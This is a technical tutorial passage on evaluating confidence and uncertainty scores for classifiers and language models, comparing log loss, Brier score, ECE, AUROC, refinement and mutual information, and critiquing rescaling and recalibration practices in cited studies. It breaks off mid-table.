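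*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) classifies the error rate as proper but not strictly proper. In a two-class problem, a model that gives the more likely class a probability of 0.51 makes the same decision as one that gives it 0.99, so both have the same error rate.

Properness concerns expected scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a model trained with NLL will give correct probabilities on new data. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a flexible model can overfit its training set and be confidently wrong on other data, and that a model that is too simple may be unable to represent the true probabilities.

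### Log loss or squared error?

A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99 has a squared error of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. Its negative log-likelihood is 4.6, on a scale that has no maximum.

Ferrer and Ramos explain the difference in terms of decisions. Suppose a system accepts answers whose confidence is at least t, and suppose that withholding a right answer costs 1/t and accepting a wrong one costs 1/(1 − t). (These are the costs for which t is the right threshold.) The system withholds a right answer with confidence c at every threshold above c. Adding up the cost over all those thresholds gives

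∫ from c to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln c

This is the log loss for a correct answer, and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives −ln(1 − c). Log loss therefore gives every threshold equal weight, while the Brier score weights each one by t(1 − t), so thresholds near 0 and 1 have little effect on it. A system that releases answers only at 99% confidence relies on the probabilities that the Brier score weights least. Ferrer and Ramos therefore recommend log loss by default, and especially for high-stakes uses.

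Log loss and the Brier score can rank models differently. Ferrer and Ramos simulated an overconfident classifier and a perfectly calibrated one on a harder version of the task. The two classifiers had the same normalized log loss, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score.

### Calibration and refinement

NLL splits exactly into a part that recalibration can remove and a part that it can't. Let π(c) be the probability that an answer with confidence c is right. Among those answers, the expected charge is −π ln c − (1 − π) ln(1 − c), which we can rewrite as

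[ π ln(π/c) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − c)) ] + [ −π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π) ]

The first bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual probability π and the stated one c. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The second is the entropy of correctness at that confidence, which is highest when π is 0.5 and zero when π is 0 or 1. Averaging over all confidences gives

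expected NLL = E[ KL(π(c) ‖ c) ] + H(r | c)

The first term measures calibration. The second, the entropy of correctness given the score, is the refinement term, and lower is better.

This example reuses the ten answers, with one confidence for answers 1 to 5, of which 80% are right, and another for answers 6 to 10, of which 40% are right. The table uses these percentages as the true probabilities.

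| Confidences | ECE | NLL | Calibration term | Refinement term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.033 | 0.587 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.587 | 0 | 0.587 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

The constant 0.6 has a lower ECE than the informative but miscalibrated pair, 0.9 and 0.3, but the pair has a lower NLL because its gain in refinement is larger than its loss in calibration. The calibration term also differs between the two groups, although both predictions are off by 0.1. Predicting 0.9 instead of 0.8 raises the group's NLL by 0.044, about twice as much as predicting 0.3 instead of 0.4.

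The Brier score splits in the same way, into the squared gap (π − c)² and π(1 − π). For the confidences 0.9 and 0.3, that gives 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the Brier split to a 1963 paper by Sanders, and its extension to proper scores in general to Bröcker in 2009.

They also contribute another way to define the terms. Refinement is the lowest expected loss that any function of the model's output can achieve, and the calibration term is the model's current expected loss minus that minimum. In the table, the best function maps 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.4. Any function of the constant 0.6 is also constant, so it can't distinguish between examples.

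A better score may still reduce the refinement term. The earlier diagnostic model, which reported 0.8 for every patient but was right for 70% of one group and 90% of the other, has a refinement term of 0.500. A score that separated the groups would lower this to 0.468. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) stresses that recalibration can't recover information lost when a model reduces its input to a score. The paper recommends improving the features or the model if this loss dominates.

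### Information about correctness

Before seeing any confidence, we are uncertain whether an answer is right by the amount H(r), the entropy of the correctness label. For the ten answers, with 60% right, this is 0.673. Seeing which of the two groups an answer belongs to reduces the uncertainty to 0.587. The reduction is the mutual information between correctness and confidence:

I(r; c) = H(r) − H(r | c) = 0.673 − 0.587 = 0.086

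A lower refinement term therefore means more information about correctness, as long as accuracy stays the same.

Researchers on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance, arrived at the same quantity. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed the mutual information between a person's accuracy and their confidence reports as a measure of metacognitive sensitivity, together with two normalized versions. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tests such measures on a face-matching task, writes it as a difference between two entropies, as above. Cacioli, in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, divides it by the entropy of correctness:

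normalized metacognitive information = I(r; c) / H(r)

The result is 0 if confidence gives no information about correctness and 1 if it fully determines correctness. For the ten answers, it is 0.086/0.673, or about 0.13. Among the four models that Cacioli tested on trivia questions, it ranged from 0.151 to 0.300. The best model's confidence removed less than a third of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct, even though its AUROC was 0.847.

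Reversing the direction of a score's ranking leaves this measure unchanged but turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. The measure can also detect patterns that AUROC cannot, such as the earlier example in which all the errors were in the middle of the range. The AUROC there was 0.5, but a four-level score that followed this pattern without exception would have a normalized information of 1.

The ten raw uncertainty scores are all different, so each one corresponds to a single answer and its outcome. Calculating the information directly from them would leave no uncertainty about the outcomes, making the scores look perfectly informative. Cacioli avoids this by sorting the scores into eight bins and correcting for the information that appears by chance when the correctness labels are shuffled.

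*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same normalization and warns that dividing by H(r) doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy, because accuracy also limits how much information the confidence can carry.

### Models A and B

Cacioli describes two imaginary models that show how far the measures can diverge. Model A always reports a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, and reports 0.95 when it is right and 0.60 when it is wrong.

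| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| NLL | 0.325 | 0.224 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.224 |
| Refinement term | 0.325 | 0 |
| Normalized information | 0 | 1 |

Model A's NLL is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325. The model is perfectly calibrated, so all of this loss is refinement. Model B's NLL is −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.40 = 0.224. The model gives every right answer a confidence of 0.95 and every wrong answer 0.60, so all of its loss is miscalibration. A user who knew that 0.60 always meant "wrong" could discard those answers and never accept an error.

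Model A has the better ECE, while Model B has the better AUROC and NLL. But the model with the better ranking doesn't always have the better NLL. If Model B reported 0.80 on its wrong answers instead of 0.60, its AUROC would still be 1, but its NLL would rise to 0.363, which is worse than Model A's. If it reported about 0.76, the two models would have the same NLL, Model A because of imperfect ranking and Model B because of miscalibration. Recalibration could fix Model B completely but wouldn't improve Model A, and NLL alone wouldn't show this difference.

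How useful it is to measure calibration separately from the total score depends on whether anyone can still change the system. Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system, because users receive its probabilities as they are and a proper score measures their overall quality. They see calibration measures as diagnostic tools for developers. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* recommends reporting the separate terms instead of a single total, which makes more sense for a developer who can still add a recalibration map.

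### Infinite penalties and clipping

A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 makes NLL infinite, however good the other predictions are. Most code avoids this by clipping, which replaces 1 with a slightly smaller number, and the choice of that number can affect the score more than anything else does.

Errors made with full confidence can greatly raise the NLL of language models that state their confidence in round numbers, and the size of the increase depends on where we clip the confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers to which it gave a confidence of 100, and the wrong ones made up roughly 14% of all its answers. These errors alone add 0.66 to the NLL if we clip at 0.99, 0.99 if we clip at 0.999, and about 5 if we clip at 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. A constant confidence of 0.78, the model's overall accuracy, would have an NLL of only 0.53.

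An NLL for stated confidences is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the clipping value. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty for each error is at most 1. Fitting a recalibration map first also works if it replaces 100 with something like the observed 79%. But an infinite NLL does reflect a serious mistake, since the model claimed certainty and was wrong. A user who took the claim literally would have accepted any bet on the answer.

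Like ECE, NLL can only be computed from probabilities. A recalibration map must first convert other scores, such as the raw uncertainty scores of the ten answers, to confidences.

### The influence of accuracy

Label NLL depends on both a model's accuracy and how well its confidence indicates when it is correct. Ashukha and colleagues found a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy across many image classifiers. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that a complex model can have a low loss because it is accurate rather than well calibrated. Mucsányi and colleagues make a similar point about perplexity, a standard measure for language models that is the exponential of label NLL. Larger models tend to have lower perplexity, but this shows only that they fit the data better overall.

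Correctness NLL also depends on accuracy, but in a slightly different way. It can be low when a model is almost always right or almost always wrong, because whether each answer is correct is then easy to predict. A model that is right 99% of the time and always reports 0.99 has an NLL of 0.056, far better than Model B's 0.224, even though its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 1% of the time and always reports 0.01 also gets 0.056.

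Ferrer and Ramos suggest dividing label NLL by the NLL of the best constant forecast, which is the entropy of the class frequencies. A value above 1 means that the model does worse than a constant forecast that ignores the input. For correctness, the divisor is H(r). Model A and the constant 0.99 both score 1, and Model B scores 0.45. The confidences 0.9 and 0.3 on the ten answers score 0.92, only slightly better than a constant.

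No one knows how low a perfect forecaster's NLL would be. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that it depends on how random the true answers are.

### Comparing models after recalibration

To address the calibration part of the problem, Ashukha and colleagues proposed in 2020 comparing log-likelihoods only after giving each model its best temperature, the constant that temperature scaling adjusts. They had noticed that rankings of image classifiers by log-likelihood could change with the temperature. On ImageNet, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image seemed to make an ensemble of networks worse, but it improved the ensemble when the versions with and without averaging each had their best temperature.

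They therefore recommend comparing models by calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. To avoid fitting and testing on the same images, they split the test set in half, fit the temperature on one half and score the other, then swap the halves. They average the results over five random splits. However, temperature scaling raised the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy from above 0.86 to above 0.95.

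If temperature scaling removes all the miscalibration, the remaining loss is what Berta and colleagues later defined as the refinement term. They used this remaining loss to decide when to stop training. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the calibration and refinement terms reached their minimums at different times, so stopping at the lowest total loss minimized neither. Stopping when the loss after temperature scaling was lowest, then recalibrating the finished model, usually gave a lower final loss on image datasets and larger tabular datasets. Results on small datasets were noisier.

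Ferrer and Ramos use the term "calibration loss" for the drop in loss after recalibration, and they recommend fitting the recalibration map on data separate from the test set. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of recalibration methods, ranks the methods by this drop.

However, a small drop doesn't prove that a model is well calibrated. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) points out that the drop is only a lower bound on the calibration term, because the fitted map may be unable to correct the errors. For example, the best temperature lowers Model B's NLL from 0.224 to only 0.215, although all 0.224 is miscalibration. Temperature scaling can't move a confidence from one side of 0.5 to the other, so the 0.60 confidence on wrong answers stays above 0.5. A map that can also shift the confidences could bring the NLL close to zero.

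Temperature scaling is reversible, so it leaves the refinement of the full set of class probabilities unchanged. But with more than two classes, it can change how inputs rank by their largest class probability, as in the earlier example where two images swapped places at T = 2. A calibrated label NLL therefore doesn't isolate how informative the largest class probability is about correctness. Measuring that requires a recalibration map that takes the confidence itself as its input, with correctness NLL as the loss.

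## How can a score without a fixed range be judged?

ECE and NLL both need probabilities. If a score has no fixed range, as with a variance or an embedding norm, we can judge only its ranking unless we first convert it to a confidence.

### The URL benchmark

Kirchhof and colleagues chose ranking when they built the URL benchmark for pretrained image models in 2023. A pretrained model turns an image into an embedding, which other people use for tasks the model's developers don't know about, such as identifying birds or finding similar shoes. The benchmark tests whether a model can supply a useful uncertainty score with each embedding, without further training on the new images.

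The developers of a pretrained model can't offer a calibrated probability of error because they don't know how many classes the later task will have, or even whether it will be classification. A model might misclassify a blurry photograph 60% of the time when choosing among 200 bird species, and 1% of the time when telling birds from cars. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the best a pretrained model can do is rank its embeddings correctly by uncertainty. Users can calibrate the score once they have data from their own task.

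They also prefer AUROC to ECE because it accepts any real number and because a constant score can't do well on it.

Their measure, R-AUROC, works as follows:

1. Compute an embedding and an uncertainty score for every image in the new dataset.
2. For each image, find the other image with the most similar embedding.
3. Mark the embedding as correct if the two images belong to the same class. (The share of correct embeddings is a standard measure called Recall@1.)
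4. Compute the AUROC of the uncertainty scores against these marks.

Kirchhof and colleagues trained eleven methods on ImageNet and tested them on photographs of birds, cars and products sold online. The best two had average R-AUROCs of 0.569 and 0.568. One learns a distribution over possible embeddings for each image, and the other predicts the classifier's loss. A reference network trained on images of the test classes reached 0.68, so the best transferred scores were less than 40% as far above chance. The embeddings transferred much better. The best pretrained network of the same type had a Recall@1 of 0.48, compared with 0.54 after training on the test classes.

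These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (Kirchhof, 2024) describes later uncertainty estimates that were pretrained on a larger scale and do transfer to unseen datasets.

The benchmark also showed why testing on familiar data isn't enough. Most models had an R-AUROC above 0.7 on ImageNet, but a model's score there hardly predicted its R-AUROC on the new datasets (rank correlation 0.09). Still, R-AUROC does seem to measure something meaningful. On five further datasets, where several people had labelled each image, models with a higher R-AUROC also tended to be more uncertain about the images people disagreed on (rank correlation 0.80).

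Kirchhof and colleagues go too far, though, in saying that higher uncertainty about an embedding increases the loss in every later task. If a photograph hides a car's badge, the model of the car may be unclear while its colour is obvious. The right ranking therefore also depends on the task, but probably less than the right probabilities do.

### The ECE of a rescaled score

Many papers report an ECE for unbounded scores anyway, after squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1. A common method is min-max scaling:

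c = 1 − (u − u_min) / (u_max − u_min)

Another option is c = exp(−u). If u is a negated log-likelihood, c is the probability the model gave to its answer. Both functions are strictly decreasing, so they preserve the ranking.

The table applies them to the ten answers, using two equal bins for ECE. It also includes min-max scaling of √u, which we would get if the scores were variances and we reported standard deviations instead.

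| Conversion | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling of u | 0.088 | 0.512 | 0.833 |
| Min-max scaling of √u | 0.021 | 0.470 | 0.833 |
| exp(−u) | 0.204 | 0.655 | 0.833 |

The answers, the labels and the ranking are the same in every row, yet the highest ECE is almost ten times the lowest. A reader who saw 0.021 reported for one method and 0.204 for another might conclude that the first was far better calibrated, although only the formula differed.

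Another problem with min-max scaling is that each confidence depends on the other answers in the test set. Suppose answer 10 again had a score of 5,000 instead of 5.0. The AUROC would stay the same, but the other nine answers would all get a confidence above 0.999, although three of them are wrong. The ECE would rise from 0.088 to 0.300 and the NLL from 0.512 to 2.47.

Min-max scaling also gives the least uncertain answer a confidence of 1 and the most uncertain answer a confidence of 0, however accurate the model is. If the least uncertain answer is wrong, the NLL is infinite.

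### How papers choose the range

A score's minimum and maximum can come from theory or from the data. For example, the entropy of n sampled answers can't exceed log n, but the highest value in a particular test set may be much lower. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) compared the two choices on 40 combinations of language model and dataset, and recorded which uncertainty score had the lowest ECE each time.

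Switching between theoretical and observed bounds changed the winner in 12 of the 40 cases (30%). Kernel language entropy never won with theoretical bounds but won five times with observed ones. Dong and colleagues call this "substantial agreement", and their own score did win most often with both sets of bounds (21 and 19 times). But because the winner changed so often, the comparison isn't a reliable guide to any single case.

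Their results also include a real case of the variance example. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of an answer's tokens, so the two always rank answers identically. For the model Falcon-7b on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, both had an AUROC of 0.622. After min-max scaling, the ECE was 0.478 for perplexity and 0.444 for the average negative log-probability. The exponential spreads out the highest values, which moves most answers closer to a confidence of 1 after scaling.

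Dong and colleagues defend min-max scaling by arguing that computing ECE requires only a number between 0 and 1, and that AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Both points are true, but min-max scaling doesn't reveal how well calibrated an unbounded score is, because the score's values don't represent probabilities until someone picks a scale for them.

The conversion is sometimes hard to identify. Taparia and colleagues describe theirs only as a monotonic normalization. For Llama 3 8B on grade-school maths, they report an ECE of 0.926 for the uncertainty measured across paraphrases. An ECE that high means nearly every answer got a failure probability at the wrong end of the scale. The AUROC was 0.518, so a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have ranked the answers about as well, with an ECE near 0.

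### Fitting a recalibration map

A sounder approach is to learn the conversion from labelled answers. The target is the probability that an answer with score u is right, P(r = 1 | u), and three simple maps are common:

- **Logistic regression** fits two numbers, a and b, in c = 1 / (1 + exp(bu − a)). If b is positive, the ranking stays the same.
- **Isotonic regression** finds the best-fitting step function that never rises as uncertainty rises. It can create ties but never reverses a pair.
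- **Binning** replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. It creates many ties, and with noisy data it can put two bins in the wrong order.

The next table shows what happens if we fit each map to the ten answers and then test it on the same ten answers.

| Map | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.079 | 0.487 | 0.833 |
| Isotonic regression | 0 | 0.330 | 0.896 |
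| Two bins of five answers | 0 | 0.587 | 0.708 |

Isotonic regression looks excellent. It gives answers 1 to 3 a confidence of 1, answers 4 to 6 a confidence of 0.67, answers 7 and 8 a confidence of 0.5, and the last two a confidence of 0. Each value is the share of right answers in its group, so the ECE is 0. The AUROC also improves, from 20 to 21.5 out of 24 pairs, because three pairs that the raw score put in the wrong order are now ties, which each count as half a pair.

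None of this is evidence that the confidences are good, because the map was fitted to the same labels. For example, suppose we fit isotonic regression to the odd-numbered answers only. In order of uncertainty, these are right, right, right, wrong and wrong, so the fit is perfect, with an ECE and an NLL of 0. If we then apply the same map to the even-numbered answers, interpolating between the fitted points, answer 4 gets a confidence of 1 but is wrong, and answer 8 gets a confidence of 0 but is right. On the even-numbered answers, the ECE is 0.311 and the NLL is infinite.

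Five answers are far too few for isotonic regression, but whatever the sample size, ECE and NLL should be computed on a different set of labelled answers from the one used to fit the map. If labels are scarce, the split-and-swap procedure that Ashukha and colleagues use for temperature scaling also works here.

### What a fitted map can and can't do

In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fitted maps for ten uncertainty scores on five language models. Each map is a small neural network whose only input is the raw score. For the perplexity of Qwen-3-4B's answers to trivia questions, the map cut the ECE from 0.627 to 0.061, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.736 to 0.735. The original ECE was therefore mostly due to the score's scale, and would have been a poor reason to reject perplexity as an uncertainty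 score.

A neural network can change the ranking. One score, based on how Gemma-2-9B's internal representation changes from layer to layer, had an AUROC of 0.175 on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. The network raised it to 0.822, almost exactly what reversing the score would give. Semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, went from 0.429 to 0.687 for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. Reversing it would have given only 0.571, so the network must have learned a relationship that changes direction somewhere along the scale.

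But a map can't add information about correctness. Srey and colleagues prove a limit that connects AUROC with the mutual information I between a score and correctness, for a model with accuracy p:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

If a model is right half the time and the score carries 0.01 nats of information about whether its answers are right, the AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. The same limit applies after recalibration, because no function of the score carries more information than the score itself. Exceeding the limit requires a second source of information. Srey and colleagues found that maps that took two different scores as inputs often ranked answers better than maps that took one.

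Their experiments with bad training labels show again that a lower ECE doesn't necessarily mean better confidence scores. For Ministral-3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, they corrupted half of the labels used to fit the map. The average ECE still fell from 0.33 for the raw scores to 0.11 for the fitted confidences. The average AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which means the fitted confidences ranked the answers no better than chance.

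Very small training sets were also risky. With eight labelled answers from PopQA, the average AUROC dropped from 0.77 to 0.26, which suggests that many of the maps reversed the order of the scores. Requiring b to be positive would make logistic regression safer here.

Recalibration sometimes made the ECE worse too. For Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA, the ECE rose from 0.082 to 0.301 while the AUROC stayed at 0.948. A likely cause is that Srey and colleagues used validation AUROC to decide when to stop training, and AUROC doesn't measure whether the map has reached the right probabilities. Validation NLL would be a better stopping rule.

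### Temperature scaling can reorder inputs

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can make two images swap places in a classifier's confidence ranking, as an earlier example showed. The raw outputs in the next table show how.

| Image | Raw outputs for three classes | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| B | 1.3, 0, −10 | 0.786 | 0.655 |

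The classifier is very slightly more confident about A at T = 1 and clearly more confident about B at T = 2.

Let g_k be the distance between the highest raw output and the output for class k. The top probability is then

1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_k / T))

where the sum runs over the other classes. With two classes there is only one gap, so the image with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. Image A has gaps of 2 and 2, and image B has gaps of 1.3 and 11.3. At low temperatures the smallest gap matters most, which favours A. Raising the temperature gives more weight to the other gaps. Both of A's rivals then gain probability, but B's third class is so far behind that it still gets almost none.

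An AUROC computed after temperature scaling therefore depends on the temperature as well as the classifier. Like the ECE, it should be computed on data that wasn't used to fit the temperature. To recalibrate the top probability without reordering the images, we can apply logistic regression to that probability instead of rescaling the raw outputs.

### Users may still need probabilities

Kirchhof and colleagues' case for AUROC is convincing when the later task is unknown. But users who need to know the size of the risk must still calibrate the score later, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the fitted map from scores to probabilities will keep working.

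Srey and colleagues tested this by fitting maps on one set of questions and applying them to another. The table shows the ECE for Ministral-3-8B, averaged over their ten scores.

| Map fitted on | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on SciQ | ECE on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fitted map | 0.271 | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA | 0.096 | 0.133 | 0.260 |
| SciQ | 0.126 | 0.065 | 0.167 |
| PopQA | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.138 |

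A map fitted on another dataset was always better than none, but its ECE was 1.2 to 2.9 times that of a map fitted on the dataset being tested. Applying a map fitted on SciQ to PopQA also lowered the average AUROC by six points compared with the raw scores. An increasing map would have avoided that loss, though its probabilities could have been just as wrong.

AUROC may not reveal such a failure. Suppose a system reports a confidence of 0.8 for half of its answers and 0.4 for the other half, and each confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Then the questions get harder, and the two groups are right only 60% and 20% of the time. The AUROC stays at 0.708, but the ECE rises from 0 to 0.2. A user who accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.5 expects one in five to be wrong, but now two in five are.

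## Do the measures pick different winners in practice?

Which uncertainty score comes out best often depends on the measure. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) tested 21 uncertainty scores on five language models, using seven measures of quality. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered trivia questions without reasoning first. That test compared 16 scores, and a different one ranked first on each of AUROC, ECE and AURC.

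| Measure | Winning score | Its result | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | BSDetector, which combines agreement between sampled answers with the model's own judgement | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| ECE | Ecc, which measures how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.406 | 0.366 |
| AURC | Stated confidence | 0.693 | 0.577 |

Ecc has the best ECE of all 16 scores but the worst AUROC, which may be partly due to a bug. Ecc should behave much like Deg, another score based on how similar the sampled answers are. But when four models reasoned before answering trivia questions, Deg had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88, and Ecc between 0.19 and 0.22. Reversing Ecc's sign would give AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81, so Ou and colleagues probably used it with the wrong sign.

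Most disagreements have other causes: the scale of the scores, differences in ranking, the accuracy of the answers, or chance.

### Scale

In the same trivia test, AUROC and ECE ranked two scores built from the same token probabilities in opposite orders. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, while perplexity corrects for the answer's length. Perplexity had the better AUROC (0.710 against 0.676) but a far worse ECE (0.739 against 0.524).

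To compute an ECE, Ou and colleagues had to convert both scores to a range from 0 to 1, and they don't explain how. Their results for the same model on grade-school maths problems, this time with reasoning, suggest that the gap comes from the scale of the scores. Sequence probability had the better AUROC (0.708 against 0.644), but perplexity had the better ECE (0.053 against 0.694). The model solved about 70% of the problems, so an ECE of 0.694 means that sequence probability gave almost every answer a confidence near 0, as we would expect from multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a long chain of reasoning.

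On the trivia questions, the answers were short and the model was right at most about a quarter of the time, so both scores were far too high, with perplexity the higher of the two. In each test, the score whose values happened to be closer to the model's accuracy had the lower ECE. The ECE gap is no evidence about which score is more useful, and a fitted recalibration map should remove most of it.

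Readers can partly check tables like these, because ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score if both use the same confidences. The figures for EigV, one of the two scores that Ou and colleagues rank best overall, fail this check on maths problems without reasoning. For Llama-3.2-1B, EigV's ECE is 0.381, but the square root of its Brier score (0.070) is 0.264. For Llama-3.2-3B, its ECE is 0.414, but the square root of its Brier score (0.117) is 0.343. Both Brier scores are the same as Deg's, so someone may have copied them into the wrong row.

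Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) do explain their conversion in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*. They tested four types of score for Llama 3.2 3B on four question sets. For sequence probability, they cap the negative log-likelihood at its 98th percentile and then apply min-max scaling. On a set of yes/no questions, this produced an average confidence of 0.587, although 79% of the answers were right. The difference, 0.203, accounts for the entire ECE. Sequence probability came second of five methods on AUROC. It came last on ECE, but only because of where the scaling put its values.

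In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) recalibrated Llama-3.3-70B's stated confidence in its answers to questions about tables. The ECE fell from 0.315 to below 0.05, while the AUROC stayed at 0.518.

### Ranking

Two models can also have nearly the same ECE when one ranks its answers far better than the other. Voss compared the stated confidence of five models on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had ECEs of 0.234 and 0.235, but their AUROCs were 0.522 and 0.812. Both models overstated their accuracy by about 23 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's average confidence was 99.5%, so it gave almost every answer a similar score, while Gemini tended to be less confident when it was wrong. GPT-4o also had the highest accuracy of the five, so a user who chose by accuracy or by ECE would pick the model with the least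 informative confidence.

Voss also tested P(True), a method that asks the model in a second step whether its answer is correct. On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions, P(True) had a lower ECE than stated confidence for all five models, but a lower AUROC for four of them. The difference was largest for Gemini:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash on TableBench | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.316 | 0.756 |
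| P(True) | 0.179 | 0.423 |

The AUROC of 0.423 has a 95% interval of 0.407 to 0.438, entirely below 0.5, so P(True) tended to give Gemini's wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. Anyone who chose P(True) for its lower ECE and then withheld the least confident answers would do worse than if they withheld answers at random.

A nearly constant score can even have the lowest ECE. Ou and colleagues tested 21 scores on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned before answering trivia questions, and maximum token probability had the lowest ECE, 0.048. Its Brier score was 0.25, which a constant confidence of 0.5 always gets. The model was right about 45% of the time, so a constant 0.5 would have had an ECE of only about 0.05. Maximum token probability had an AUROC of 0.479, while the two scores with the best AUROC, 0.882, had an ECE of 0.131.

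### Accuracy

Some methods change the answers as well as the uncertainty scores, so accuracy also affects the comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for choosing a diagnosis from a written description of a patient. The table shows results for four existing methods on a set of published case reports, averaged over six language models.

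| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen diagnosis | 0.464 | 0.760 | 0.333 | 0.479 |
| Stated probability | 0.536 | 0.695 | 0.157 | 0.401 |
| Agreement across eight prompts | 0.520 | 0.694 | 0.213 | 0.425 |
| Agreement across repeated answers | 0.767 | 0.584 | 0.187 | 0.211 |

Agreement across repeated answers is by far the most accurate method, but its uncertainty score barely identifies its errors. Withholding the most uncertain fifth of cases lowers its error rate only from 23.3% to 21.1%. That is still the lowest risk of the four methods at 80% coverage, because it made fewer errors to begin with. The method with the best AUROC is wrong on 48% of the cases it accepts. Stated probability has the best ECE. If a clinic had to use one of the four as it stands, at 80% coverage, it should choose agreement across repeated answers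 despite its poor AUROC.

Sharma and colleagues also propose a new method, M-SMC, in which the language model writes example descriptions for each possible diagnosis and a program compares them with the patient's description. M-SMC had an accuracy of 0.960 and an AUROC of 0.923. They report that its excess AURC was about one-thirtieth of the existing methods', and argue that this difference comes only from ranking because excess AURC removes the effect of accuracy.

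But excess AURC removes that effect only partly. A random score has an excess AURC of about 0.356 at the accuracy of the first method in the table, and only 0.039 at M-SMC's. Dividing each method's excess AURC by the value for a random score gives 0.1096/0.356 = 0.31 for the first method and 0.0037/0.039 = 0.09 for M-SMC, so M-SMC's advantage is about threefold. After this division, the study's seven methods, including two variants of M-SMC, rank in exactly the same order as they do by AUROC. The calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over six models.

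Differences in accuracy are harder to notice when a paper doesn't report accuracy for each method. For Qwen3-4B on maths problems without reasoning, Ou and colleagues report a slightly lower AUROC for stated confidence than for sequence probability (0.593 against 0.610) but a much better AURC (0.689 against 0.938). The two methods can't have scored the same answers, because another score in that test has an ECE of 0.918. That implies an accuracy of at most about 8%, and at that accuracy even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.72. The model must have given better answers when the prompt also asked for a confidence.

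### Chance

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same trivia questions and kept 99 for analysis. They averaged each stated confidence with the share of three further answers that agreed with the first. For DeepSeek, this raised the AUROC from 0.956 to 0.973 and the ECE from 0.0286 to 0.0321, so averaging appears to help when judged by AUROC but hurt when judged by ECE.

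But DeepSeek made only nine errors, and the 95% interval for the change in AUROC runs from −0.03 to 0.09. Marking a single answer differently could change the ECE by up to 1/99, or 0.010, nearly three times the observed change. So AUROC and ECE may not really disagree here. Meyer and colleagues rightly conclude that their data don't support a general benefit from averaging.

Chance can matter in larger tests too. On 500 maths problems, Hobelsberger and colleagues found that sequence probability had the best AUROC (0.838) and CoCoA the best ECE (0.081). CoCoA multiplies the negative log-likelihood of an answer by how much the answer differs from other sampled answers. They call CoCoA clearly the best calibrated, but its ECE was only 0.023 lower than that of sequence probability (0.104). With 500 answers and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated score could have an ECE of about 0.05 by chance, so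 this difference isn't convincing.

### How closely do the orderings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same methods. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the calculation for the seven methods that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Rank 1 is best, and d is the difference between a method's two ranks.

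| Method | AUROC | Rank | ECE | Rank | d² |
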